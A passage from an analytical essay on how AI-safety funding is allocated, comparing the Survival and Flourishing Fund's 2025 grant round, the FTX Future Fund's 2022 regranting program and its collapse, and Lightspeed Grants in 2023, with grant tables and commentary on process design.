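| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | 274 | 749 | 0 | 0 | 1,022 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 286 | 47 | 48 | 402 | 783 |
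| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |

The largest grant went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Grants also went to SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and Palisade, which demonstrates dangerous behavior in AI systems. Another grantee, PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence), brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. The eight largest grants made up about a third of the money.

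Having separate panels of recommenders clearly changed how much money grantees received. Without the Freedom recommenders, MIRI and PIBBSS would probably have received very little. It's less clear that the separate panels changed which applicants got funded. Seventeen grantees got money only from the Freedom recommenders, for a total of $1.82 million, or an average of about $107,000. These include AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, and a team at Rethink Priorities that studies how to compare different moral views. Another ten grantees got money only from the Main recommenders, and three only from the Fairness recommenders.

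Thirty-six of SFF's 88 grants, with about 62 percent of the money, went to organizations it had also funded in 2024. Many of the other recipients had received SFF money before 2024, so well below 52 of the grants went to first-time recipients.

A place on the list doesn't guarantee a steady income. MIRI received $54,000 in 2024 and about 30 times as much in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants to reapply each time because they will probably face different judges. This gives rejected projects another chance, but it also makes it hard for a group to plan its hiring, since next year's panel might judge it very differently.

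#### Matching pledges

SFF's main new idea for 2025 was matching pledges, and one stated goal of the pledges was to diversify funding. SFF's announcement lists 29 pledges, worth $8.83 million in total, that require new fundraising. To collect the full amount, the recipients would need to raise about $15.4 million from other donors.

Groups could ask for anything from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar, and most picked one to one. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose three to one, so it needed $90,000 from others to collect $270,000 from him. GovAI, FAR.AI, Lightcone and the Effective Institutions Project chose the lowest rate, and together they account for about $9.1 million of the outside money.

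The $15.4 million probably overstates how much new money the pledges attract. A group that already expects a large gift from another foundation can agree to a demanding matching rate, get the boost in SFF's algorithm and then use that gift to collect the match. The group then has two funders, but the pledge hasn't changed what either would have done. The pledges should work better for a group like MIRI, which had to raise $1.39 million by the end of 2025 and could tell smaller donors that each dollar would bring in another.

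### What the simulated average shows

The simulated average allocated nothing to MIRI or PIBBSS, though Freedom recommenders gave each more than $1 million. Under it, $1.51 million, or 42 percent of the money, would have gone to FAR.AI, GovAI and Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that a consensus SFF panel would have dropped the unusual groups and funded the respectable ones.

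The numbers don't support this, because the simulated average's grants depend on what the real recommenders have already given. Suppose it assigns the same value to two projects. The first dollar to each is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $2 million. If enthusiastic recommenders have already given $1.5 million to the first project and nothing to the second, the next dollar is worth 2.5 at the first and 10 at the second. A simulated average with $500,000 would give it all to the second project, where the last dollar is still worth 7.5, so its grants would wrongly suggest that it assigns no value to the first.

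Conversely, once the simulated average has funded FAR.AI, another dollar there is worth less to every real recommender who likes it. The Main recommenders gave GovAI nothing, but some of them may have valued it highly and found that others had already funded it.

Some organizations that received large gifts from real recommenders also received money from the simulated average, however. The AI Futures Project received $1.89 million from real recommenders and $144,000 from the simulated average, while the AI Policy Institute received $1.54 million and $93,000. This is weak evidence that those two had broader support than MIRI or PIBBSS. It's weak partly because the simulated average's gifts may have come early, before the real recommenders had given much.

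Two of the six Main recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and couldn't fund it under the conflict rules that Mowshowitz described for 2021. If the average included them as zeros instead of leaving them out, it would have understated MIRI's support among the other ten recommenders by a sixth.

Matching pledges could also distort the comparison, because they boosted an applicant's evaluations. GovAI and FAR.AI took most of their money as pledges at the lowest rate, which brings in the most outside money per dollar from Tallinn. But the boost can't be the whole explanation, because Lightcone and the Effective Institutions Project, the other two groups that chose that rate, got $40,000 and nothing, respectively, from the simulated average.

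The results for 2024 looked very different, which is the best reason not to read much into 2025. In 2024 the simulated average accounted for $1.69 million, spread over 43 of the 80 grants, with only 18 percent going to its top three recipients. Three groups got money only from the simulated average: The Future Society, which works on AI policy, the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, and a history project at Columbia. Presumably several recommenders liked each of these somewhat, but none enough to fund it ahead of other groups. In 2025, every group that got money from the simulated average also got some from a real recommender.

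Averaging can still fund research that a cautious committee would not usually choose. In 2025 the simulated average allocated a total of $280,000 to the theoretical research of John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor and to the Eisenstat Research Program.

To find out what a consensus panel would have funded, SFF would have to rerun the round and allocate the whole $34 million by the simulated average. That allocation would probably have included MIRI. Recommenders are free to publish their own curves, and if enough of them did, an outsider could approximate the result.

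### Speculation grants

Speculation grants spread decisions beyond the panel. Speculators approve requests throughout the year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says most recipients get the money within a month, compared with six to eight months for a full round. In 2025, 82 of the 88 successful applicants already had a speculation grant. These grants totaled $7.67 million, but SFF later converted about $0.9 million of that into matching pledges.

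Just over half of the speculation grants were for $40,000 or less, so they served mainly to get groups into the main round. PIBBSS got $20,000 from a speculator before the panel recommended about $1 million. But some speculators determined how much a group received, because a group gets whichever is larger, the speculation grant or the panel's recommendation. In 2024, speculators awarded $480,000 to a lab at the Australian National University that works on machine intelligence and ethics, and the panel later recommended $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $495,000 from speculators over two years, while the panels recommended $138,000.

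In 2025, seven groups received a total of $590,000 more than the panel thought they should. That's under 2 percent of the round, which seems a small excess to accept for letting individuals act quickly on their own judgment.

The speculators also influence which applications get reviewed in the main round. SFF doesn't require recommenders to review applications that speculators passed over, so one of the twelve recommenders can miss a project they might have supported.

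In 2024, the Fairness track's first year, eight of the groups that its recommenders funded had no speculation grant. These groups received $1.87 million, or 83 percent of the track's money. They probably got in because SFF or a recommender made an exception for them. In 2025, all but $5,000 of the track's money went to applicants who had received a speculation grant. The track therefore reached more unfamiliar groups in 2024, when its recommenders relied less on the speculators, which suggests that this reliance affects who gets funded.

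The explanation may be more innocent. SFF could have recruited applicants once for a new track, then left them to apply in the normal way. Outsiders can also get funding. Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell received a $40,000 speculation grant in 2025, and the Fairness recommenders then supported the lab.

Speculators may also have a reason to choose projects the panel will like. SFF puts money back into their budgets when it settles a round. If the amount depends on how much the panel recommended for their picks, a speculator who backs unusual projects will have less to give next time. Speculators would then become good at predicting the panel's choices, which would make them less useful for correcting those choices.

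Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of SFF's software, by contrast lets its evaluators recommend any organization in the world, including one that never applied. This keeps projects from getting stuck before the right person sees them, though evaluators are still most likely to think of organizations they already know.

SFF's legal rules also prevent it from funding independent researchers unless a charity is willing to receive the money, so Wentworth and Lorell get their funding through Lightcone. Finding such a charity is fairly easy for researchers with friends in the field but hard for others.

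### Grants that some judges disowned

If one enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded, the fund will sometimes support projects that other recommenders think are bad. Recommenders publicly disowned three of the 168 grants in the 2024 and 2025 tables.

At least two recommenders disowned the 2024 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules. The institute received $119,000 from the Freedom recommenders. In 2025, one recommender disowned a $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology, and at least two disowned $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company.

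Ovelle also got $108,000 from the simulated average, even though several judges didn't want to fund it at all. This is probably because the software still doesn't accept negative values, so a few strong supporters can get a project funded even if others think it is harmful. If so, averaging gives little protection against harmful projects, even though such protection is one of the main reasons to want a consensus.

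Recommenders disowned only three grants in two years. Perhaps they rarely disagreed strongly enough to disown one, or talked each other out of the worst ideas before the process ended, as the 2021 panel did. They may also hesitate to embarrass a small organization or a colleague.

### Theme rounds and a second donor in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund connects all three of its theme rounds for 2026 (climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement) to AI, though applicants don't have to make that connection. AI could speed up clean energy or increase demand for power. How people treat animals now may influence the values developers build into AI systems. People who can improve their own intelligence might be better able to keep pace with machines.

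These rounds have new judges, whom the organizers planned to choose for their expertise, and probably new recipients, but the same speculators as the main round. None of the speculators specializes in a theme, so a climate group has to convince a generalist to be sure that a climate expert will read its application. Speculators can also move an application to another round if they think it has a better chance there.

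The theme rounds also make up a smaller share of the year's money than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness tracks, so the main round was supposed to distribute at most $28 million. With Moskovitz as a second donor, it reached $63.13 million, by Manifund's count. The theme rounds, with recommendations due by the end of November, were supposed to make up 30 percent of the year's money. If they kept to their budgets of $2 million to $4 million each, their share is between 9 and 16 percent.

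The theme rounds won't do much for an unusual AI safety project even if they go well, since they mostly add other causes. Such a project depends more on the main round, where SFF had over twice as much money as it had planned for. The extra money could help projects further down the recommenders' lists. But the 2021 panel also had plenty of money, and most of it went to organizations its members already knew how to judge.

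## The FTX Future Fund's regrantors, 2022

The FTX Future Fund paid regrantors to find projects, whereas SFF's recommenders mostly choose among groups that apply. In 2022, the Future Fund set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors to give away, over five times what SFF distributed that year.

Most of the fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX exchange. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Its stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, which covered pandemics, forecasting and economic growth as well as AI. The team included Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism.

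### How the program worked

In its launch post on February 28, 2022, the FTX Future Fund argued that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, and said it would give budgets to independent people who might. It began with a pilot group of about 20 regrantors and expanded to more than 100 in early April. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement and its results up to mid-June. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, mostly towards the lower end. The fund also signed up more than 60 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could send in suggestions on a short form. Staff gave those suggestions some deference.

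Some regrantors came from the staff's networks, and the fund also let people apply or nominate others. The staff wanted people with ideas the fund would otherwise miss, and leaned towards those who didn't already have easy access to money. They warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would get no budget. Still, they described the pool they drew on as people who "share our values", which limits how much the regrantors' judgments were likely to differ.

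A regrantor had to come up with the idea for a grant, talk to the people involved and vouch for the quality of the work. The staff then checked the proposal for possible harms, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the wider community, usually within 72 hours. If they found no problem, they approved the grant and paid it themselves, so regrantors never held any money. The staff could veto any grant. They also said in advance that they would be less likely to approve grants to organizations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things.

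The fund paid regrantors based on how much they granted and how good the grants were. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later chose to support the same projects. Regrantors could also get a bigger budget if the staff wanted to see more of their work. Tying rewards to the staff's later decisions makes sense if those decisions are a good measure of quality, but it also rewards regrantors for guessing what a handful of people at the fund will like. SFF's speculators may have a similar reason to guess their panel's preferences.

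The fund had more trouble getting regrantors to spend at all than with hasty spending, which seemed a risk because it paid them for volume and their budgets expired after six months. By mid-June more than half had made no grants, although most had only had their budgets for about ten weeks. A few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more.

The staff also decided partly at random who took part in which version of the program. They wanted to compare several versions, and they thought random selection would cause less resentment over who got a budget.

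### Where the money went

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Besides the regrants, it had held an open call, which gave anyone three weeks to apply, and its staff had made grants to projects they found themselves. The table's percentages are approximate because they are based on the rounded figures Beckstead and colleagues published.

| | Regrants | Open call | Staff grants |
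|---|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31M | $27M | $73M |
| Average grant | $185,000 | $391,000 | $2.9M |
| AI's share of the money | 35% | 19% | 7% |
| AI's share of the grants | 36% | 22% | 4% |
| Share of grants under $50,000 | 65% | 9% | 12% |
| Share of money in grants of $500,000 or more | 74% | 56% | 97% |

The fund's main goal for the year was to test new ways of giving, but regrantors moved less than a quarter of the money, though they made almost two-thirds of the grants. More than half the money went out in the usual way, through the staff's own 25 grants. These included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The staff had expected the best projects of this sort to mostly get funded anyway, and wrote that their experience fit this expectation.

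The regrantors put 35 percent of their money into AI, compared with 7 percent for the staff. They made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and supplied more than half of its AI money. These percentages are weak evidence that letting more people decide moved money towards AI safety, because each depends heavily on one grant. A $5 million regrant to the research nonprofit Ought probably makes up almost half of the regrantors' AI money, and without it AI's share of the regranted money falls to about 23 percent, not far above the open call's share. The staff's 7 percent is a single grant. The number of grants is a more reliable measure here, and it shows that regrantors favoured AI more than the other two channels did, perhaps because many of them worked in it or knew people who did.

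The clearest difference is in small grants. Regrantors made 110 grants of under $50,000, averaging about $18,000, while the open call produced six. A foundation can easily spend more on staff time reviewing a grant of that size than the grant is worth. A regrantor who already knows the applicant's work can skip most of the checking.

But those 110 grants totaled only about $2 million. Although the program had over 100 budget holders, eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up about $23 million, or three-quarters of the regranted money. Grants that large are the ones a foundation's own staff can most easily make time to investigate.

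The fund's grantmaking slowed after June. According to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*, the fund's website gave a total of $160 million in September, $28 million more than in June. Staff had already listed about $25 million of grants in June as likely to go through soon, so unless the website was out of date, regrantors can't have added much over the summer.

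### Were the recipients new?

Ought, which got the largest AI regrant, was already well known to funders, and SFF's panel had debated its work the year before. It wanted the money for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. AI Impacts, an established research group, got up to $250,000 to repeat a widely cited 2016 survey that asked experts when AI would outperform humans. The Federation of American Scientists, a decades-old organization less connected to the field, got $1 million for work on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers.

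Many of the smaller grants went to individuals. Andi Peng got $42,600 for salary and computing power to do alignment research, and Thomas Kwa got $37,500 for AI safety research. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety. ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students, got up to $490,000. Regrantors also put $50,000 into prizes for a contest at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in which entrants tried to detect whether a neural network had hidden behavior triggered by certain conditions. Prizes like this can reach researchers who wouldn't think of applying to a safety funder.

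Most of the students and career changers had probably received little or no funding before, but Beckstead and colleagues don't say how many had been funded before. If that guess is right, the regrantors brought in new people, but with a small part of their money.

The staff judged the program favorably. They thought that most of the regrants were opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have known about, and were about as good as the projects they funded in other ways. They also estimated that about 80 percent of the regranted money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without giving the regrantor's opinion much extra weight.

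Those two estimates are consistent if the regrantors mostly found projects that the staff hadn't heard of but liked once they saw them. The regrantors would then have been useful for finding projects, but their judgment would have replaced the staff's on only about $6 million of grants. We can infer very little about the small grants from the 80 percent figure, because all 110 of them together came to only about a third of that $6 million.

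The best-documented case comes from biosecurity. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on the subject full time. Leach's job offer from a law firm was about to expire. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it. According to the fund's staff, he would not have done this work without the grant, and a slow process or one that waited for applications would not have funded him.

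The open call was also meant to reach outsiders. Staff hoped technology founders who had read about these risks would propose new projects, but most of the applications they liked came from people already working in these areas or in the effective altruism community. One exception in AI was Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, who received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. The FTX Future Fund listed him among the applicants it might not otherwise have considered. None of the AI regrants it described is as clear a case of an established academic moving into the field.

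Open calls may still be able to find new people despite this result. One commenter on the update pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone outside the community, perhaps with a full-time job, to work out a fundable idea. Another, Minh Nguyen, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but didn't hear about the fund until mid-April, after the deadline.

The open call also depended heavily on first impressions. First reviewers scored 20 percent of the about 1,700 applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund supported 18 percent of that group, which accounts for roughly 60 of the 69 successful applications. It funded less than 1 percent of the applications that scored lower.

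The staff preferred regranting partly because it took less than half as much of their time per dollar. That comparison covers only the fund's own team. Dominik Peters asked in the comments whether a similar estimate included the regrantors' hours, a fair question because the program had handed much of the work to over 100 paid part-timers. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that an open call probably takes more of applicants' time, which would favor regranting. The open call drew over 1,700 applications and led to only 69 grants, so the total time applicants spent must have been considerable.

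### Should the regrantors have been anonymous?

The FTX Future Fund published a list of regrants but not the names of the people who chose them. When someone asked about this under the launch post, the fund answered that it had no plans to publish the regrantors' names for now. In July 2022, a user called quinn raised the issue again in the comments on Beckstead and colleagues' update, asking why there was no way to find and email, for example, every regrantor interested in a given problem.

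Jeff Kaufman guessed that a public list of regrantors would get them swamped with requests. He also thought it would defeat the purpose, because the fund wanted regrantors to use what they already knew about the projects around them, not sort through strangers' pitches as ordinary grantmakers do. Quinn replied that well-written cold emails needn't be a nuisance.

Ryan Carey worried instead that applicants who knew who the regrantors were could tailor a pitch to each one, and that someone with a harmful project could keep asking until one of them said yes. This is a problem when each regrantor can act alone, but it was less serious at the Future Fund, where the staff screened every grant for harm.

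A commenter called Gavin said publicity would make regrantors wonder whether anyone who was nice to them was after money, since people's friends in the community are often also their colleagues. Gavin knew a former grantmaker who had quit partly because of this, and Gavin also said they would probably turn down a public role. Linch, another commenter, wasn't sure that this was much worse than what already happens to anyone who can offer a job or a useful introduction.

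Gavin also saw drawbacks to secrecy. Secret regrantors may favor their friends without anyone noticing, and people have a reason to move to the San Francisco Bay Area and socialize with anyone who might have a budget. Until then, the open call had balanced this by giving everyone else a way to apply.

But by then the open call was over, and the staff had no plans for another in the next couple of months. They had also dropped the public forms for recommending a grant or expressing interest in working on a project, because the forms had produced less useful information than they'd hoped. From that summer on, a researcher who didn't know any regrantors could mostly only hope that one would come across their work, as happened to Leach. Linch suggested that such people apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate fund with its own application process.

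The case for privacy is strongest for small grants, where a regrantor's main advantage is knowing people and there isn't much money to misuse, and weaker for the eleven large ones. An outsider who wanted to know whether a regrantor had funded a friend's organization had to trust that the staff had checked. Gavin proposed a compromise in which regrantors would post anonymously about what they were looking for and attach a form. This would have let strangers approach regrantors without exposing the regrantors to lobbying at parties, but it wouldn't have let anyone judge a regrantor's record. Manifund, which credits the Future Fund with pioneering the model, publishes its regrantors' names so that people can judge their records.

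### The collapse

In November 2022 FTX could no longer pay back its customers. The fund's whole team resigned on November 10, as Fortune reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

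Some grantees had made plans that depended on grants they never received. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, counting on a $158,000 grant for his fees and living costs. The fund hadn't paid it when FTX failed. He told Howcroft that his college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day.

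Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing the bankruptcy can try to recover money it paid out before it failed, in order to repay its creditors. This is called a clawback. Payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy are especially vulnerable, and the people managing FTX's bankruptcy had two years to file claims. A grantee might have to repay money they had spent on rent months earlier.

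Nobody could tell grantees how likely this was. In *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel described an onslaught of questions from grantees within days. The counsel couldn't answer most of them, partly because Open Philanthropy was the only client. By April 2023, about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted a single bankruptcy lawyer, Mark Felger. He told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand and that many planned to wait. But one American student was trying to return more than $150,000, and The Logic reported that the University of Toronto was preparing to give back its grant for a platform that collects academics' forecasts.

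The largest settlement that grantees have described publicly came in December 2023. Effective Ventures was then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and several other projects. It announced in *EV updates* that it had paid FTX's managers $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organizations, partly because FTX's collapse had made the downsides of centralization much more obvious.

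By the spring of 2024, FTX's managers had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to an independent examiner's report that a lawyer at Open Philanthropy summarized in *FTX Examiner Report*. The figure covers all of FTX's giving, more than 1,200 donations, so it can't be compared with the Future Fund's total. The managers' lawyers had started with the biggest donations and concluded that the smallest weren't worth pursuing. But the Open Philanthropy lawyer knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment.

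FTX's managers sued Lightcone Infrastructure in May 2024 (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). That November, they filed over thirty more suits within a few days, against charities, political groups and other crypto exchanges (White, *Not just one bad apple*). They wanted $1.2 million back from SecureBio, a pandemic prevention group that had won its grant in the open call, and about $570,000 from Nonlinear, which now works on AI safety. They also sued the prediction market company Manifold Markets for $508,000, which it had received to let users turn play money into real donations.

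The two-year deadline passed that same month. In January 2025, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* told grantees that they should now be safe unless they had been sued or had agreed to extend the deadline. But a grantee in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there might be six years. Another, whose grant was probably too small to pursue, waited until the deadline passed and then gave all of it to charity.

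Most people with small regrants probably never had to repay anything, but many spent two years unsure whether they would. They were often the students and career changers the Future Fund had been pleased to find, and they were the least likely to have savings or a lawyer.

### The missing evaluation

The staff had planned to run the trial until the end of September, then review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically. They were also working on a standard way to estimate their grants' cost-effectiveness. FTX collapsed about six weeks after the trial was due to end. There's no sign that anyone published an evaluation, so the best evidence on the largest regranting program in the field is still an update its own staff wrote in the program's fourth month.

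That update deserves some trust because the staff admitted that the open call was disappointing. But they had designed the regranting program and liked it, and they wrote that it was too early to judge most of the outcomes that mattered. They couldn't yet know whether the students would stay in AI safety or whether the new projects would be useful.

The partly random assignment could have made the evaluation unusually good. If chance decides whether similar people get a budget or only a recommendation form, any consistent difference in the grants they bring about comes from the budget. Parker Whitfill, commenting on Beckstead and colleagues' update, also wanted to find out what kinds of people make good regrantors. Economists do something similar with courts, where cases go to strict or lenient judges by chance.

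Whitfill's comparison doesn't quite work, because courts assign cases at random, while regrantors looked for their own. If one regrantor's grants turned out better, this might reflect better judgment or just more talented friends. Another of Whitfill's ideas seems more practical. The fund could have checked, a few years later, how applicants who scored just above its cutoff had done compared with those who scored just below it. This would have required the fund to track people it rejected and to stick fairly closely to its cutoff.

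An outsider could still attempt part of this. The Internet Archive has copies of the fund's grant lists, although Smith (2022), in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, found them shorter than expected and wondered whether they were complete. Someone could look up the students and researchers on the regrant list and see what they're doing four years later. But without the regrantors' names or a list of rejected projects, they would have nothing to compare the grantees with, and some grantees would surely have ended up in AI safety without a grant.

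### Many judges, one donor

For about nine months, the Future Fund made the field less dependent on Good Ventures. It added a second very large donor and, through the regrantors, many new people who could get a project funded. When FTX failed, the fund could make no more grants. Having many people choose the grants did not prevent this, because nearly all the money came from Bankman-Fried's fortune.

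If FTX had been one of ten equal donors to the regrantors, its failure would have cost them about a tenth of their money. Regranting can draw on several donors. But it's much easier to persuade one rich person to try an experiment than to persuade ten, and a donor who can put $100 million into a trial probably has most of their wealth in one company.

The fund could have reduced the damage by setting money aside before promising it. A separate account holding a year's grants would have paid for Kettnaker's PhD if FTX had only had a bad year. It wouldn't have protected much against fraud, because FTX's managers could have taken that money too. The regrantors' job was to check the people they funded, and they weren't asked to check where the money came from.

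## Lightspeed Grants: one fast round in 2023

Seven months after FTX failed, Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lightspeed Grants, a program for people who wanted project funding and a quick decision. Habryka set out the plan in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023). He had made grants for SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund for more than five years, and he thought a funder could treat applicants much better.

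Habryka also complained that an organization left waiting months for a funding decision may change its whole strategy because of the uncertainty. Delays hurt small experiments most, since someone who tests an idea in a few weeks may then wait several months to learn whether they can continue. Donors add to the delay by playing what he called "donor chicken", where each waits to see if another will pay first.

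### The timetable

Lightspeed opened in early June 2023 with a budget of $5 million and took requests from $5,000 to $5 million. Habryka promised that the form would take one or two hours and that applicants would hear back around the start of August. Applicants who needed a faster answer could ask for a "venture grant" and get a reply within 14 days. Unlike at SFF, individuals could apply without first finding a charity to receive their money, because Lightspeed had arranged for Hack Club Bank to receive it when needed.

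The first commenter on the launch post asked why anyone should believe the dates, since other funders in effective altruism had promised replies and never sent them. Habryka called this a fair criticism. Another commenter thought that "lightspeed" implied a turnaround of about 24 hours.

Some applicants who wanted a quick answer from Lightspeed probably waited more than two weeks, although Habryka later recalled that everyone got one within that time. On July 29, more than three weeks after applications closed, Lightspeed emailed over 200 people who had asked for both a venture grant and a place in the main round. It told them that the time for venture grants was over and that they would probably hear by August 14. One of them, who wanted to monitor wastewater for disease in Nigeria, was still waiting months later because Lightspeed's email of August 8 had bounced. Habryka also recalled that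 the main decisions went out on time or a week or two late.

Most Lightspeed applicants probably had a decision five or six weeks after the deadline, compared with six to eight months for a full SFF round. Lightspeed's advantage over the Long-Term Future Fund was less clear. A report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues on that fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023 gives a median response time of 29 days. But half the fund's applicants waited longer than that, and they couldn't know in advance whether they would, so Lightspeed's main improvement was a decision date that people could plan around.

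### A second panel for the same donor

Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and SFF's round in the second half of 2023. Both used software that Lightcone had helped build, and a commenter asked how they differed, apart from speed.

Habryka answered that Lightspeed was a kind of spinoff from SFF, meant to create more competition between ways of distributing money for Tallinn and other donors. It had its own panel of about five evaluators, none of whom had sat on SFF's previous panel or would sit on the next one. Its allocation method was close to SFF's, except that evaluators who backed the same project split its cost. Tallinn could still see the evaluations before deciding how much to give.

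The new panel gave applicants a second group of judges, which is useful even when the donor is the same. But Lightspeed had picked its evaluators partly for their networks, including whether they knew the applicants and the people who could vouch for them. This speeds up checking but favors applicants who already know people in the field. SFF's speculators made the venture grants from their existing budgets, so those grants weren't independent of SFF. Habryka planned to recruit a separate group for the next round.

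According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF then took them into account to avoid giving anyone too much. This dealt with donor chicken between the two programs, though that is easiest to do when both panels have the same main donor.

### Six hundred requests

Lightspeed received about 600 requests. Applicants gave a default amount and a maximum, totaling about $150 million and $350 million respectively. The panel recommended $9.62 million, about 6 percent of the default total. It made 95 grants, so roughly one request in six succeeded. The Long-Term Future Fund had accepted 37 percent of its applications in the period Bergal and colleagues cover.

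Habryka, who evaluated applications himself, found $15 million to $20 million in grants that he would have made by the standard he'd used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He guessed that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. These estimates are more useful than the low success rate for judging whether good projects went without money, because many of the requests may have been bad.

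If Habryka was right, Lightspeed could pay for between a third and two-thirds of what deserved funding, and at least $130 million of the $150 million either fell short or needed more investigation than he had time for. I'd treat the estimate with some caution, since he was looking for more donors. His earlier standard also came partly from years when money was plentiful, such as 2021, so a project that met it might not have met a sensible standard in 2023.

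Extra money arrived late in the process and led Lightspeed to reverse some rejections. This is probably why the published table splits the total into a first tranche of $5.67 million, close to the original budget, and a second of $3.95 million. Twenty-seven of the 95 grants were funded entirely from the second tranche. They include $1,000 for interpretability tools, which help researchers see what happens inside a model, $191,000 for a researcher listed as Carey, and a total of $405,000 for three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an established organization.

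### Who got the money

The median grant was $54,900, and the largest was $493,000.

| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Share of money | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 42 | $0.82M | 9% | Krachun, AI safety research, $9,900; Bhatt, AI safety research, $40,000 |
| $50,000 to $199,999 | 36 | $3.49M | 36% | Farnik, interpretability, $60,000; Jha, agent foundations, $100,400 |
| $200,000 or more | 17 | $5.31M | 55% | Palisade Research, $401,627; FAR.AI, $472,577 |

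Lightspeed made no grants of $500,000 or more, whereas grants of that size made up most of the money in the Future Fund's regrants. It put more into mid-sized grants, which can pay one person for a year or keep a very small team going.

Fifty of the 95 entries in the table are under a person's name, and together they account for about $3.87 million, or 40 percent of the money. Some of these grants paid for things other than one person's salary, including an alignment summit ($187,500) and an assistant for the philosopher Nick Bostrom ($59,200). Many went to independent researchers working on alignment. The table lists $269,200 for Hebbar's theory of cognition, $266,000 for Payor's alignment research and $244,500 for Wang's work on AI safety. Thibodeau got $88,000 for alignment research, and Hu got $10,600 to learn the skills for it.

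Three grants, totaling $138,900 or 1.4 percent of the round, went to people campaigning to stop or pause AI development: $88,900 for a moratorium movement listed under Elmore, $30,000 for a similar project listed under Colbourn, and $20,000 for the campaign group PauseAI. The amount is small, but campaigners like these depend on donors more than most researchers do. The panel gave far more, $404,200, to a proposal for AI safety litigation.

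A cautious committee seems less likely to have made some of the other grants. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a writer and researcher, got $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition, $22,500 for one on stimulants and $19,300 for one on scientific paradigms. A study of war strategy got $30,000.

The round also funded people whom funders already knew. In the launch post, Habryka had listed seven past grants from SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund as examples of what he wanted to support. Four of those recipients appear in Lightspeed's table: FAR.AI, the podcaster Daniel Filan, the video maker Robert Miles, and SERI MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. But only eleven of Lightspeed's 95 recipients also got a recommendation from SFF's panel that round. Many of the rest were individuals who would have struggled to apply to SFF, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference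 came from the new judges and how much from letting more people apply.

The $9.62 million slightly overstates what Lightspeed added. In four cases, SFF's speculators had already given the recipient more than Lightspeed's second tranche would have, so the second-tranche amounts in those cases, about $450,000 in total, added nothing. SERI MATS, for example, had an $885,000 speculation grant, which covered Lightspeed's whole recommendation of $297,818.

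The outcomes of the grants are hard to trace because, for 68 of the 95, the SFF table gives no purpose beyond the project's short name and refers readers to an announcement that Lightspeed had not yet made.

### The cost of running it

Lightspeed paid five evaluators $20,000 each, for a total of $100,000, or about 1 percent of the money they distributed. That isn't extravagant, since an evaluator who spent only ten minutes on each of the 600 requests would have needed 100 hours to read them all once.

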